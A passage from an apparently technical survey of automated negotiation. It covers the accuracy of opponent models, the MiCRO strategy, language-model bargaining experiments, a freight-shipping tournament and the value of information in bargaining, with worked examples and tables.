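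Three artificial models served as benchmarks. The perfect model is the opponent's true utility function, and the worst model is 1 minus that function, so it ranks all offers in reverse order. The opposite model is 1 minus the agent's own utility function, which Baarslag regards as a good first guess before any offers arrive. A learned model that scores below the opposite model is worse than a guess the agent could make from its own preferences alone.

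Baarslag compared ten accuracy measures, which fall into three groups:

- Some compare the estimated and true utilities of all possible offers, for example by their correlation or by the number of pairs of offers that the model ranks in the wrong order.
- Some compare only the estimated and true weights of the issues.
- Some compare only the Pareto-optimal offers, for example by the percentage of them that the model identifies as Pareto-optimal.

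The same model can score badly on one of these measures and well on another. If a model estimates every offer at half the seller's true utility, its average error is large, but it ranks the offers perfectly. A bidding strategy that only looks for the seller's favourite among similar offers would then make the same choices as it would with the true utilities. An agent that uses its model to calculate the Nash solution with reservation values also needs accurate utility levels. The right accuracy measure therefore depends on how the bidding strategy uses the model.

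#### A threshold in the example

The price and delivery example shows how accuracy can stop paying. Suppose that the buyer has correctly learned the seller's scores for the options but not the weights. Let $w$ be its estimate of the seller's weight on price, which is really 0.3. It then estimates the seller's utility at $1 - w$ for low-slow and $0.5w$ for middle-fast, and prefers low-slow if

$$1 - w > 0.5w, \qquad \text{so if} \qquad w < \tfrac23.$$

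The same condition decides the buyer's other close choice, between middle-slow (worth 0.35 to it) and high-fast (worth 0.3). Any estimate below 2/3 therefore leads to the same offers as perfect knowledge, and any estimate above 2/3 leads to the wrong offer in both choices.

| Estimated weight on price | Correlation with the seller's true utilities | Offer sent instead of low-slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (true) | 1.00 | none |
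| 0.5 | 0.93 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | middle-fast |

The last row is the opposite model, since the buyer's own weight on price is 0.7. Improving a model from 0.72 to 0.93 achieves the entire possible gain, so improving it further to 1 adds nothing. In a scenario with thousands of offers, the agent faces many such choices, each with its own threshold. Improving the model then corrects a few choices at a time, so the gain rises gradually and flattens out as the remaining errors affect fewer and closer choices.

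Coehoorn and Jennings found no significant loss from errors of up to 0.1 in each weight. In the 2012 test, the three best frequency models estimated preferences in slightly different ways, but their results were within 0.0003 of each other in negotiations timed by a clock. They all remained at least 0.0025 below the perfect model, so their errors still reduced performance.

### How much the model matters beside the other parts

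To compare how much the opponent model, bidding strategy and acceptance strategy matter, a tester has to vary all three. Baarslag did this in the last experimental chapter of the 2014 thesis, combining different versions of each and measuring how much each contributed to the whole agent's utility. The bidding strategy contributed far more than either the opponent model or the acceptance strategy.

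This agrees with the small gains of 2012. With a clock, the best and worst models, including the perfect one, differed by 0.021. Bidding strategies can differ much more, because they determine how far the agent concedes, whereas the model only helps choose between offers that are about equally good for the agent. A designer with limited time should probably improve the concessions first and then add a fast frequency model.

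The ranking of the parts holds only for models used in this way. If an agent used its knowledge of the opponent to decide how far to concede, its bidding and modelling would be harder to separate, and a perfect model could help it much more.

### Giving language models the truth

In an agent built on a language model, opponent modeling is hard to separate from bidding, because the same model reads the messages, estimates the other side's preferences, writes the next offer and decides whether to accept. A tester can still put the opponent's true preferences in the prompt (the text the model receives as instructions), but cannot be sure that the bidding strategy stays the same. The result then measures how the language model responds to the information, which may be very different from how much the information would help a fixed strategy.

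*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of the language model Qwen3-235B negotiate the purchase of a car, with ten terms such as price, colour and warranty. An informed agent received a correct list of the other side's priorities, ranked as critical, important or flexible. The list gave less information than a perfect opponent model because it left out the exact weights. Each condition had 100 negotiations. Utility runs from 0 for no deal to 1 for an agent's ideal contract.

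| Who was informed | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the buyer raised its utility by 0.016, about one standard error. Informing the seller lowered the seller's utility by 0.044 and raised the buyer's by 0.069. These averages probably cover only the talks that ended in a deal, as in the paper's second experiment. If so, counting each failure as 0 increases the seller's loss to about 0.07 and removes the buyer's gain. Either way, the captured share would be meaningless for the seller, because the informed seller did worse than the uninformed one, which makes the denominator negative.

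The informed agents understood the information but used it poorly. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to read the agents' written reasoning and compare the beliefs in it with the truth. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of the informed buyers' beliefs matched one of the seller's five most important terms and the direction of its preference. But sellers tended to move towards what they believed the buyer wanted, often without gaining anything on their own priorities in return. The final price depended strongly on the first price either side named and only weakly on how much price mattered to each of them.

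Requiring the agents to state a concession and a demand before each offer did not help. When both sides were informed, the share of talks without a deal rose from 13% to 20% with this requirement, and the agreements were no closer to Pareto-optimal. Without the requirement, informing both sides reduced the average distance from a Pareto-optimal contract from 0.084 to 0.053.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) compares language models bargaining over a price when both know each other's reservation values and when only one knows the other's. The uninformed agent opened with a price beyond its opponent's true reservation value in 66% to 71% of trials, against 5% to 7% under full information. It conceded more afterwards but still finished ahead. The informed agent opened slightly less aggressively than it did under full information and conceded more. Part of the uninformed agent's advantage came from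 the agents' messages. When GPT-5.2 agents could see only each other's offers, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, but the uninformed seller's advantage hardly changed.

Giving both sides the truth also has mixed effects. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models, each negotiating with a copy of itself. In one of their games, two agents exchange units of two resources in at most eight messages. Utilities are additive, and an agent that makes no deal keeps what it started with. In the first condition, agents knew only their own values. In the second, they also knew the order of the other side's values, and in the third, the exact values. The third condition is full information, because the exact values give each agent a perfect opponent model, including the reservation value. Each model played 90 markets in each condition.

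| Language model | Share of the maximum joint gain, knowing the order | Share of the maximum joint gain, knowing exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

The two models that did nearly perfectly with the order alone did worse with the exact values, and the two weaker ones did better. Exact values help an agent find a good exchange, but they also let it work out how much it can demand before the other side is better off refusing. With exact values, several models made more counter-offers that raised their own gain but reduced the total. The maximum joint gain here is the max-sum solution measured from no deal, so a model can move away from it even when one of its two copies gains more.

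Erdogan and colleagues also measured finding a good deal separately from reaching it, which can partly substitute for swapping parts. They used the true utilities to score the best feasible offer that either agent proposed, then subtracted the score of the final outcome. In a game where a buyer and a seller bargain over one price, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.1 proposed more balanced prices when they had exact information, but their final results were less balanced. The balance score of those results, which is 1 for an equal split and 0 for no deal, fell from 0.71 to 0.17 for Grok 4.7 and from 0.77 to 0.57 for GPT-5.1.

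To measure the value of the information alone, a tester can keep the bidding and acceptance strategies in ordinary code and use the language model only to estimate the opponent's preferences. The substitution procedure then works as it did in 2012, and the captured share again measures how good the language model's estimates are.

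## How close agents without full information come

*An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (de Jonge, 2022) introduced MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers), a strategy that often comes close to the reference outcomes without trying to learn about its opponent. De Jonge intended it as a benchmark for other strategies, not for practical use or for negotiating with people.

### MiCRO's rule

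Before the talks, MiCRO sorts all possible offers from best to worst for itself. On each turn it does the following:

1. Count the different offers it has received so far, $n$, and the different offers it has made, $m$.
2. If $m \le n$, prepare to make the next offer on its list. If $m > n$, make no new concession.
3. Accept the opponent's last offer if it is at least as good as the worst offer MiCRO is now willing to make, and no worse than no deal.
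4. Otherwise, send the new offer. If $m > n$, or if the new offer would be worth less than no deal, repeat an earlier offer picked at random.

MiCRO moves one place down its ranked list of offers for each new offer it receives, however good or bad that offer is. De Jonge justifies this by arguing that an agent cannot judge the size of an opponent's concession without knowing the opponent's utilities. MiCRO needs only its own ranking of the offers, not a utility function.

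The table shows two MiCRO agents negotiating over price and delivery.

| Turn | Agent | Least it will accept | Value to it of the last offer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | 1 | – | proposes low-fast |
| 2 | Seller | 1 | 0 | proposes high-slow |
| 3 | Buyer | 0.85 | 0 | proposes low-normal |
| 4 | Seller | 0.85 | 0.35 | proposes middle-slow |
| 5 | Buyer | 0.7 | 0.35 | proposes low-slow |
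| 6 | Seller | 0.7 | 0.7 | accepts |

The two agents agree on low-slow, which is the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and max-sum solution, although neither has seen the other's utilities. MiCRO is also hard to exploit. If the seller repeated high-slow, a MiCRO buyer would propose low-fast and low-normal and then repeat those two until the deadline, leaving both sides with 0.3.

Most successful competition agents predict how far the opponent will concede and refuse to settle for less. De Jonge points out that this works against an opponent with a fixed concession schedule, but that if every agent adapts this way, a stubborn agent does best because the others give in to it. A stubborn agent cannot exploit MiCRO.

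### Why counting offers can lead to the Nash solution

As two MiCRO agents concede, each is willing to accept a growing set of offers from the top of its own list. They can agree once the two sets share an offer. De Jonge calls the utilities at this point the balance values and shows that they often lie close to the Nash solution.

The match is exact if, for some Pareto-optimal offer, both agents have the same number of offers at least as good as it. Without ties, that offer is in the same place on both lists, say the $k$th. Any offer that both agents would accept earlier would be better for both of them, and no such offer exists because the $k$th is Pareto-optimal. The agents therefore first meet at the $k$th offer. In the example, low-slow is third on both lists.

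For each of the 35 domains used in the 2012 and 2013 competitions, de Jonge compared each agent's balance value with its utility under the Nash solution and recorded the larger of the two differences. This difference was at most 0.1 in 29 domains and at most 0.05 in 20. In those 20, if two MiCRO agents reach a deal, each gets at least its Nash utility minus 0.05. De Jonge saw no obvious reason for such a close match.

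This evidence has two limits. The calculation set all reservation values to 0, whereas most of de Jonge's tournaments kept the original ones, which can move the Nash solution. Also, an agreement near the Nash solution may not be near the max-sum solution. If the Nash solution gives each agent 0.6 and the max-sum solution gives them 1 and 0.3, a pair that reaches the Nash solution gets 100% of the Nash reference and 92% of the max-sum reference.

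MiCRO can also miss the Nash solution by a wide margin. Suppose five couriers can each provide fast delivery, and neither side cares which one does. The buyer's list now starts with five versions of low-fast, followed by low-normal and low-slow, while the top of the seller's list is unchanged. The buyer's first five offers are all versions of low-fast, while the seller works down from high-slow to middle-normal. The buyer then proposes low-normal, and the seller accepts because its own next offer would also be low-normal. The buyer gets 0.85 and the seller 0.35.

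The extra couriers changed nobody's preferences, so all three reference solutions are still low-slow. But six offers are now at least as good as low-normal for each agent, so the two lists meet there. A builder can check for this problem before testing by counting the offers that each agent likes at least as much as the reference outcome.

### Scores against the competition's best agents

De Jonge ran MiCRO against top agents from four years of the competition, with 180 seconds per session. Each average below includes the sessions in which an agent negotiated against a copy of itself.

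| Opponents | Domains | MiCRO's average | Best rival's average | MiCRO against MiCRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top four of 2012 | 9 | 0.689 | 0.66 (AgentLG) | 0.790 |
| Top three of 2013 | 18 | 0.68 | 0.65 (MetaAgent) | 0.745 |
| Top three of 2018 | 18 | 0.667 | 0.654 (Beta One) | 0.745 |
| Top three of 2019 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 (AgentGG) | 0.753 |

MiCRO won three of the four tournaments and tied for first in the other. In all four, it did better against its own copy than any other agent did against its own, and much of its lead came from these self-play sessions. Without them, its lead over Beta One falls from 0.013 to 0.005, and it ties with AgentLG.

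The averages give weak and strong opponents equal weight, so De Jonge also treated each table of scores as a game in which two players each choose an agent to represent them. In every tournament, if both players chose MiCRO, neither gained by switching to another tested agent. This makes the pair an empirical equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium among the tested agents only. Among the 2018 agents, a pair of Beta Ones was also an empirical equilibrium, but each player scored 0.708, compared with 0.745 for a pair of MiCROs.

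MiCRO's record in competitions is mixed. According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, it finished ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023. A later analysis of the 2022 entrants found that it formed the best empirical equilibrium among them. It may have ranked low that year partly because the sessions were repeated, which let other agents learn from earlier ones.

### Does opponent modelling matter less, or are the domains too easy?

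These results may mean that opponent modelling matters less than researchers had supposed, since an agent without it beat or matched agents that relied on it. The 2012 substitution test supports this interpretation, because even a perfect opponent model brought only a small gain.

De Jonge favours the view that the competition's additive two-party domains are too simple to show what opponent modelling is worth, and that modelling is still an essential part of negotiation. De Jonge asks researchers to test new agents on harder problems, such as domains where the value of one issue depends on another, or at least to compare them with MiCRO.

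The evidence favours the second reading. Most of the domains happen to be balanced in the way that suits MiCRO. Agents also have plenty of time, so they have little need to predict what an opponent will accept. In a domain with 390,625 offers, two MiCRO agents always agreed within 80 seconds.

MiCRO's small steps are a disadvantage when there are few turns. In the price and delivery example, two MiCRO agents would fail to agree if the talks ended after five turns. In a session of 10 rounds, the shortest in the 2024 league, MiCRO might propose no more than its ten favourite offers, and in a large domain these may all be unacceptable to the other side.

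The tournaments also do not isolate the effect of modelling. MiCRO has no opponent model, but it also concedes differently from its rivals, so they may have had useful models and lost because they conceded badly.

### The conditions for MiCRO to be optimal

De Jonge's theory covers consistent opponents. A consistent agent never refuses an offer at least as good for it as one it has already made. It also never proposes or accepts a deal worse for it than an offer it has refused, unless it has first proposed the refused offer itself. For example, a consistent seller that has turned down $75 asks for $75 before dropping its price to $50. Against a consistent opponent, MiCRO never agrees to a deal below its balance value. De Jonge proved in 2024 that MiCRO is optimal among consistent strategies under conditions that typically hold in the competition.

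An inconsistent opponent can do better if it knows enough. Suppose the seller knows the buyer's column of the table and that the buyer uses MiCRO. The buyer opens with low-fast, and the seller refuses every offer it receives.

| Seller's offer | Value to the buyer | Least the buyer will accept | Buyer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| middle-normal | 0.5 | 0.85 | proposes low-normal |
| high-slow | 0 | 0.7 | proposes low-slow |
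| high-normal | 0.15 | 0.65 | proposes middle-fast |
| high-fast | 0.3 | 0.5 | proposes middle-normal |
| middle-slow | 0.35 | 0.35 | accepts |

The seller gets 0.85, the value to it of its one-sided best offer, whereas a MiCRO seller would have got 0.7. The first seller is inconsistent because it refuses low-slow, worth 0.7 to it, after proposing middle-normal, worth 0.5. Its first four offers are decoys, each new enough to make the buyer concede another step but too poor for the buyer to accept at that moment.

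The seller needs the buyer's utilities because the order of its offers matters. If it sent middle-normal fourth instead of first, the buyer would accept it and the seller would get only 0.5. With a perfect opponent model and knowledge of the opponent's strategy, this seller therefore gains 0.15, even though two MiCRO agents reach the Nash solution without any information. A pair of MiCROs is thus not an equilibrium on this table once a strategy like the seller's is available, even if the empirical equilibria suggest otherwise.

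### MiCRO with three parties

*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) extends the rule to talks in which every party must accept a deal. With several opponents, the rule needs a replacement for $n$. If MiCRO matched the opponent that had made the most new offers, two MiCRO agents would keep conceding to each other while a third agent conceded nothing. Matching the average has a similar weakness. The extended version therefore makes a new offer only if every opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has.

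This rule alone can get the agents stuck. Suppose the second agent is one offer behind the others. The first agent waits for it and repeats an old offer. The second agent prefers that offer to its own next one, so it accepts and makes no new offer. The third agent is also waiting for the second, and it refuses. No agent's count has changed, so the same thing can happen again. Counting an offer that an agent accepts as one it has made fixes this, because accepting an offer is as much a concession as proposing it.

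The new version faced the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions in ten three-party scenarios. The tests covered every combination of three agents, including those with copies of the same agent, and every way of assigning the three utility functions.

| Agent | Average utility | Standard error | Sessions with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.0035 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 0.0032 | 98.3% |
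| PonPoko | 0.796 | 0.0040 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 0.0031 | 99.0% |

MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 is only about two standard errors, so it may be due to chance. The two empirical equilibria were three MiCROs, which averaged 0.837 each, and three PonPokos, which averaged 0.746. As the third agent alongside one MiCRO and one PonPoko, MiCRO scored 0.631, less than any of the other three agents in the same position, apparently because two tough agents can wait too long for each other.

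### A tournament with scarce partners

A tournament from November 2026 tested a wider range of methods in a market where agents also competed for partners. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues simulated freight shipping. Every shipper negotiates the price of transporting a shipment with every carrier at the same time, and each pair has twelve turns. A matching procedure then gives each shipper at most one carrier, favouring low prices for shippers and high prices for carriers, so an agent can agree on a price and still lose the deal to a rival.

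Both sides lacked full information. A carrier knew the route's reference price exactly and could ask for anything from 7.5% below it to 7.5% above. A shipper knew the most it could afford, its sale price minus the cost of the goods, but had only a noisy estimate of the reference price. An agent could see its own negotiations but not its rivals'.

Nine kinds of agent played on both sides. R follows a fixed schedule of concessions, and RV also compares closing now with continuing. IS samples possible reservation prices for the opponent and tests seven candidate offers against them. OPT uses the opponent's last offer to guess what the opponent would accept, then chooses the offer with the best expected result. OPT2 instead fits a trend to all the opponent's offers. ML learned to imitate OPT2's offers, and ML2 also learned when to accept. RL learned by trial and error in isolated negotiations,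 and RL2 did so with rivals present.

The table gives average results in dollars per negotiation. A carrier's margin is the agreed price minus the reference price, and an agent without a match scores 0.

| Agent | Carrier margin, balanced market | Carrier margin, few carriers | Carrier margin, few shippers | Shipper profit, balanced market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | 99 | 112 | 65 | 1,039 |
| RL | 90 | 142 | 41 | 1,125 |
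| OPT2 | 84 | 114 | 64 | 1,056 |
| OPT | 80 | 79 | 75 | 1,083 |
| IS | 71 | 115 | 31 | 1,069 |
| ML | 46 | 61 | 60 | 1,064 |
| RL2 | 29 | 36 | 36 | 788 |
| RV | −22 | 0 | −40 | 1,067 |
| R | −46 | −19 | −62 | 1,094 |

In the balanced market, the top four carriers did not differ significantly from one another. Among the shippers, the only significant differences were RL2's losses to all eight others. A good carrier was not necessarily a good shipper. R was the worst carrier but the second-best shipper.

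RL did best among carriers when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce it found a match in only 16% of negotiations, compared with 62% in the balanced market. It had trained without rivals, so it had not learned that an agreed deal could go to someone else. RL2 kept a match rate above 90% as a carrier but earned little. The number that described how its other negotiations were going never changed in training, so RL2 could not learn to respond to it. In one recorded round, its shipper version opened at about 94% of the most it could pay, and the carriers accepted at once.

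De Avila-Armenta and colleagues contrast this with MiCRO's success and suggest that modelling the opponent helps when the difficulty comes from the market. The shipper results weaken that explanation, as they acknowledge, because OPT2 and ML2 came seventh and eighth of the nine shippers in the balanced market. MiCRO did not take part, and it would probably have done badly, because an agent that lowers its price one cent at a time can concede only five cents in six offers.

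#### Adding a reference price

The tournament ranks the agents against each other and does not compare them with a full-information optimum, but one is easy to work out for a single pair. Suppose the route's reference price is $2,000, the shipper's sale price is $5,000 and its goods cost $2,000. The shipper gains from any price below $3,000. The carrier scores 0 without a deal, so it gains from any price above $2,000. The Nash solution is $2,500, which gives each side $500.

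The rules bar the carrier from asking for more than $2,150, so its own offers can earn it at most $150, or 30% of its gain under the Nash solution. ML2, the strongest carrier, had an average margin of 6.6% of the reference price in the balanced market, which would be $132 on this route. It therefore fell far short of an equal split, mostly because of the cap on its offers.

Carriers could earn a margin above 7.5% of the reference price only by accepting a shipper's offer above their own maximum. RL must have done this often when carriers were scarce, since its margin averaged 10.6% even with unmatched negotiations counted as 0. The high average came from overgenerous shippers, but it would look like excellent bargaining to a reader who did not know the limit.

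The rules also let carriers accept prices as low as $1,850, which is worse for them than no deal. R and RV lost money this way, and shippers gained. A tester who mistook the lowest permitted price for the carrier's reservation price would calculate the Nash solution as $2,425 instead of $2,500.

A fair reference for one pair also depends on the other negotiations in the market. If the shipper has already agreed on $2,100 with another carrier, it gains only from prices below $2,100, and the Nash solution for a new carrier falls to $2,050.

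### Language models in the same market

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also tested nine language models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Each model received its own price limits and the history of its talks, and negotiated 40 times in each role. It competed with R, OPT2 and ML2 on its own side of the market. The table shows these three and the largest language models.

| Agent | Carrier margin ($) | Carrier matches | Shipper profit ($) | Shipper matches |
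|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | 69 | 100% | 1,118 | 99% |
| OPT2 | 64 | 100% | 1,149 | 100% |
| R | −61 | 100% | 1,163 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25 | 82% | 1,264 | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −21 | 100% | 909 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0 | 3% | 4 | 3% |

The language models did significantly worse than OPT2 and ML2 in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. Llama 3.3 made the highest shipper profit, but its lead was not significant. DeepSeek-R1 70B almost never answered within the 90-second limit because it did not fit in the memory of the single graphics card.

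Among the carriers, DeepSeek-R1 70B nevertheless counts as significantly better than R. It scored almost exactly 0 because it hardly ever made a deal, whereas R often made deals that were worse than no deal. Measuring scores from the Nash solution would have shown that both were far from a good result.

These results are weak evidence about current language models, because all nine models date from 2024 or early 2025 and each ran with a single prompt. The comparison is more useful as a warning to designers planning to run a small model on their own hardware, since a few dozen lines of ordinary optimisation code may bargain better and respond immediately.

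Stronger models have come close to a computed optimum, as GPT-6 Sol did in the exchange games of Erdogan and colleagues. But those models played copies of themselves and were scored jointly, so a model could do well by finding good exchanges even if a tougher opponent, such as OPT2, would have taken most of the gain.

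## When the reference is not an upper bound

A result computed with full information is an upper bound, a number no agent can exceed, only for some quantities and some opponents. In other cases, the argument that an agent without the information should not do better than one with it fails. A tester who picks the wrong reference may report that an agent scored 121% of it, or may blame two agents for missing a deal that no pair could have made.

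### One agent can beat a bargaining solution

In the price and delivery example, a buyer can get 0.85 from a soft seller, one that accepts any offer better than no deal. That is 121% of the buyer's Nash reference of 0.7. A score above 100% is possible because a bargaining solution divides the gains by some standard of fairness, and a buyer that meets a weak opponent can take more than its fair share.

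The max-sum solution is an upper bound on the sum of the two utilities. No session on this table can produce a sum above 1.4, so the average score of all the agents in a tournament cannot exceed 0.7, but a single agent's average can. Suppose one design always gets 0.85, whichever side it plays, and leaves its opponents with 0.35. It finishes 0.15 above the reference, although its sessions average only 0.6 per agent.

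The buyer's one-sided best offer, also worth 0.85, is a better candidate for a ceiling on the buyer's score. But it is a ceiling only if opponents refuse deals that are worse for them than no deal, and two of the carriers in the freight tournament lost money by accepting such deals. A seller with the same flaw would accept low-fast and give the buyer a score of 1. The only ceiling that holds against every possible opponent is the value of the buyer's favourite offer, which is too high to be useful for judging agents.

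The simplest remedy is to publish both sides' scores next to the reference. If the buyer scores 0.85 and the seller 0.35 against a reference of 0.7 each, a reader can see that the buyer's extra 0.15 came out of the seller's share.

### Learned models that did better than the perfect one

No learned model in the 2012 test beat the perfect model on average across all opponents, but the results against individual opponents are more mixed. For each of the eight opponents, the table shows how much the perfect model and the best learned model against that opponent gained over using no model, in negotiations timed by a clock.

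| Opponent | Gain, perfect model | Gain, best learned model | Which model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gahboninho | 0.0676 | 0.0561 | Agent X |
| IAMcrazyHaggler | 0.0399 | 0.0388 | HardHeaded |
| Time-dependent, $e$ = 0 | 0.0085 | 0.0085 | three frequency models |
| Offer decreasing (works down its own ranking) | 0.0060 | 0.0065 | N.A.S.H. |
| Time-dependent, $e$ = 2 | 0.0022 | 0.0036 | Agent X |
| Time-dependent, $e$ = 0.2 | 0.0015 | 0.0019 | Agent X |
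| HardHeaded | 0.0015 | 0.0039 | IAMhaggler (Bayesian) |
| Time-dependent, $e$ = 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | Agent X |

Against four of the eight opponents, at least one learned model gained more than the perfect model. The margin was widest against HardHeaded, a competition agent whose own opponent model is also one of the six tested. Against it, the IAMhaggler model gained 0.0039 and the perfect model 0.0015.

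Much of this is probably noise. If Baarslag and colleagues divided their 17,920 matches evenly between the two kinds of deadline, each figure in the table averages 140 matches. If the difference between two versions in the same match-up has a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of their average difference is 0.05/√140, or about 0.004. The margin of 0.0024 against HardHeaded is little more than half of that. Comparing the best of six learned models with the one perfect model also favours the learned models, since the highest of six noisy numbers will often beat a single one. The amount of noise may differ between opponents, though. Three frequency models and the perfect model all gained exactly 0.0085 against the most stubborn opponent, which suggests that those matches hardly varied.

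Baarslag and colleagues suggest that gains against HardHeaded were small because its own opponent model is good enough for it to propose Pareto-optimal offers unaided, which leaves the other side little to improve. This explains how noise could reorder the gains, but not why a learned model should outperform the perfect one.

An imperfect model can beat a perfect one without any luck, because the fixed bidding strategy sends whichever offer in its range the model rates highest for the opponent. This rule is sensible for getting an offer accepted, but poor for an agent that wants as much as possible for itself. Suppose the buyer's range runs from 0.7 to 0.85 and contains low-slow, worth 0.7 to the buyer, and low-normal, worth 0.85, and the seller will accept either. With a perfect model, the buyer sends low-slow and gets 0.7. With no model and a coin toss, it gets 0.775 on average. The frequency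 model that a randomising seller misled earlier rated the two offers as equally good for the seller, so a buyer that uses it and breaks ties in its own favour sends low-normal and gets 0.85.

The wrong model wins here because the strategy concedes more when its model is accurate. A narrower range limits the loss, and the ranges in 2012 were presumably narrow, but the margins in the table are also tiny. A tester who sees a learned model score higher than the perfect one should therefore run more matches first, then check how the strategy uses the model. Capping the captured share at 100% would hide the problem. The top row of such a test is also more accurately described as "the same agent with the true utility function" than as the best possible result.

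The perfect model's gain also depends heavily on the choice of opponents. In the table, Gahboninho and IAMcrazyHaggler account for 84% of the total. Without them, the average gain would have been 0.0034 instead of 0.016, and the 2012 test would have shown almost no benefit from knowing the opponent's preferences.

### Preferences, reservation value and code

The perfect model of 2012 contained only the opponent's preferences. The agent still did not know how low the opponent would go or how it chose its offers. Giving the agent these pieces of knowledge one at a time does not always raise its score.

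Suppose the buyer makes the last offer to a seller whose reservation value is 0.3. Before the buyer learns this value, it thinks 0.3 and 0.4 are equally likely, so its best offer is low-slow, as calculated earlier. One version of the seller accepts any offer better than no deal, while the other follows its designer's instruction to refuse everything below 0.5.

| What the buyer knows | Buyer's result, seller accepts anything above 0.3 | Buyer's result, seller refuses below 0.5 |
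|---|---|---|
| The seller's utility function | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The reservation value as well | 0.85 | 0.3 |
| The seller's code as well | 0.85 | 0.7 |

In the second row, the buyer proposes low-normal, which is worth 0.35 to the seller. The second seller refuses, and the buyer gets 0.3 despite having full information in the game-theoretic sense. The less informed buyer in the first row did better because its caution happened to suit this seller. Kraus's agent in the fishing dispute had the same trouble when it played Canada.

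The true ceiling for one agent against one program is the result of the best reply to that program's code. The tester has the code and can search for this reply by running many strategies against it. The best average found this way is a lower estimate of the ceiling, since a better strategy may exist. For instance, testing only ordinary strategies against a MiCRO buyer would miss the seller that gets 0.85 by using decoy offers. The tester must also choose each strategy before seeing the random draws, because picking the best one for each session afterwards gives a total that no agent could have expected to reach.

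### When the opponent knows that the agent knows

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) starts from a proof by David Blackwell about a "game against Nature", in which the environment doesn't react to what the decision maker knows. Blackwell showed that if the decision maker updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses optimally, adding noise to its observations can never raise its expected utility.

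A negotiating program with fixed code counts as part of nature in this sense, even if it responds to every offer it receives. The condition is that nobody rewrites the code because the agent has obtained better information. The buyer in the second row of the last table lost only because it acted on a false belief about the seller's code, so it wasn't choosing optimally.

Blackwell's argument fails once the opponent knows about the information and adapts. Bertschinger and colleagues use an example with two manufacturers who each choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and production costs nothing. If they choose at the same time, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9, or about 0.111. Now let the second manufacturer see the first one's quantity before choosing its own. The first produces 1/2, because it knows that the second will see this and cut back. The second does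 best to produce 1/4 and earns 1/16, or about 0.063, which is 44% less than it earned without the information. If it ignored what it saw and produced 1/3 as before, the price would fall to 1/6 and it would earn only 0.056.

#### A good of uncertain quality

The same thing can happen in a negotiation over a single item. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market where only the owners know the quality of their cars. In a two-party version, a good of quality $q$, uniform on 0 to 1, is worth $q$ to the seller and $1.5q$ to the buyer. The buyer always values it more, so trade would always create a gain.

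If neither side knows $q$, the good is worth 0.5 on average to the seller and 0.75 to the buyer, so both expect to gain from a sale at any price in between. At 0.625, each expects to gain 0.125.

Now suppose the seller knows $q$ and the buyer knows this. At any price $p$ up to 1, the seller sells only if $q$ is below $p$, so the average quality on sale is $p/2$. That is worth $0.75p$ to the buyer, so the buyer loses $p/4$ on average whenever it buys. Above 1 the seller always sells, but the good is worth only 0.75 to the buyer on average. The buyer's best bid is therefore 0, and no trade takes place.

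If the seller knows $q$ and the buyer doesn't realize this, the buyer still agrees to 0.625, and the seller sells only when $q$ is below 0.625. On average, the seller gains $0.625^2/2$, or about 0.195, and the buyer loses 0.098.

| Who knows the quality | What happens | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | trade at 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Seller, and the buyer is unaware | trade at 0.625 if $q$ is lower | 0.195 | −0.098 |
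| Seller, and the buyer is aware | no trade | 0 | 0 |
| Both | trade at $1.25q$ | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The seller's knowledge raises its payoff by 0.07 if it stays secret and lowers it by 0.125 if the buyer finds out. The entire gain is restored when both sides have full information, and also when both are completely ignorant. A tester who used the last row as a reference for the third row would conclude that two perfectly rational agents had scored 0%.

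A seller in the third row would pay not to know the quality if it could prove to the buyer that it didn't know. It could instead prove the quality. Akerlof notes that merchants who can recognise and guarantee good cars may earn up to the difference between the two sides' valuations.

In practice, buyers often fail to draw the right conclusion. In a laboratory version of this example, the bidder makes an offer for a firm worth between 0 and 100 to its owner and 50% more to the bidder, and the owner knows the value. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2007) reports that people typically bid between 50 and 75, although the best bid is 0. At a bid of 60, the informed owner gains 18 points on average and the bidder loses 9. Charness and Levin then removed the owner and had participants bid on one of 100 face-down cards under the same rules. Many still bid too much, with an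 average of nearly 40 in most versions. When the researchers restated the bids as plain lotteries, about 80% chose correctly, so the difficulty seems to lie in working out what it means for a bid to succeed. Against such buyers, a seller profits from knowing the value even when they are aware that it does. Both results for the seller are therefore correct, a gain of 0 against an equilibrium buyer and an average gain of 18 points against a buyer who bids 60.

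#### How general is the problem?

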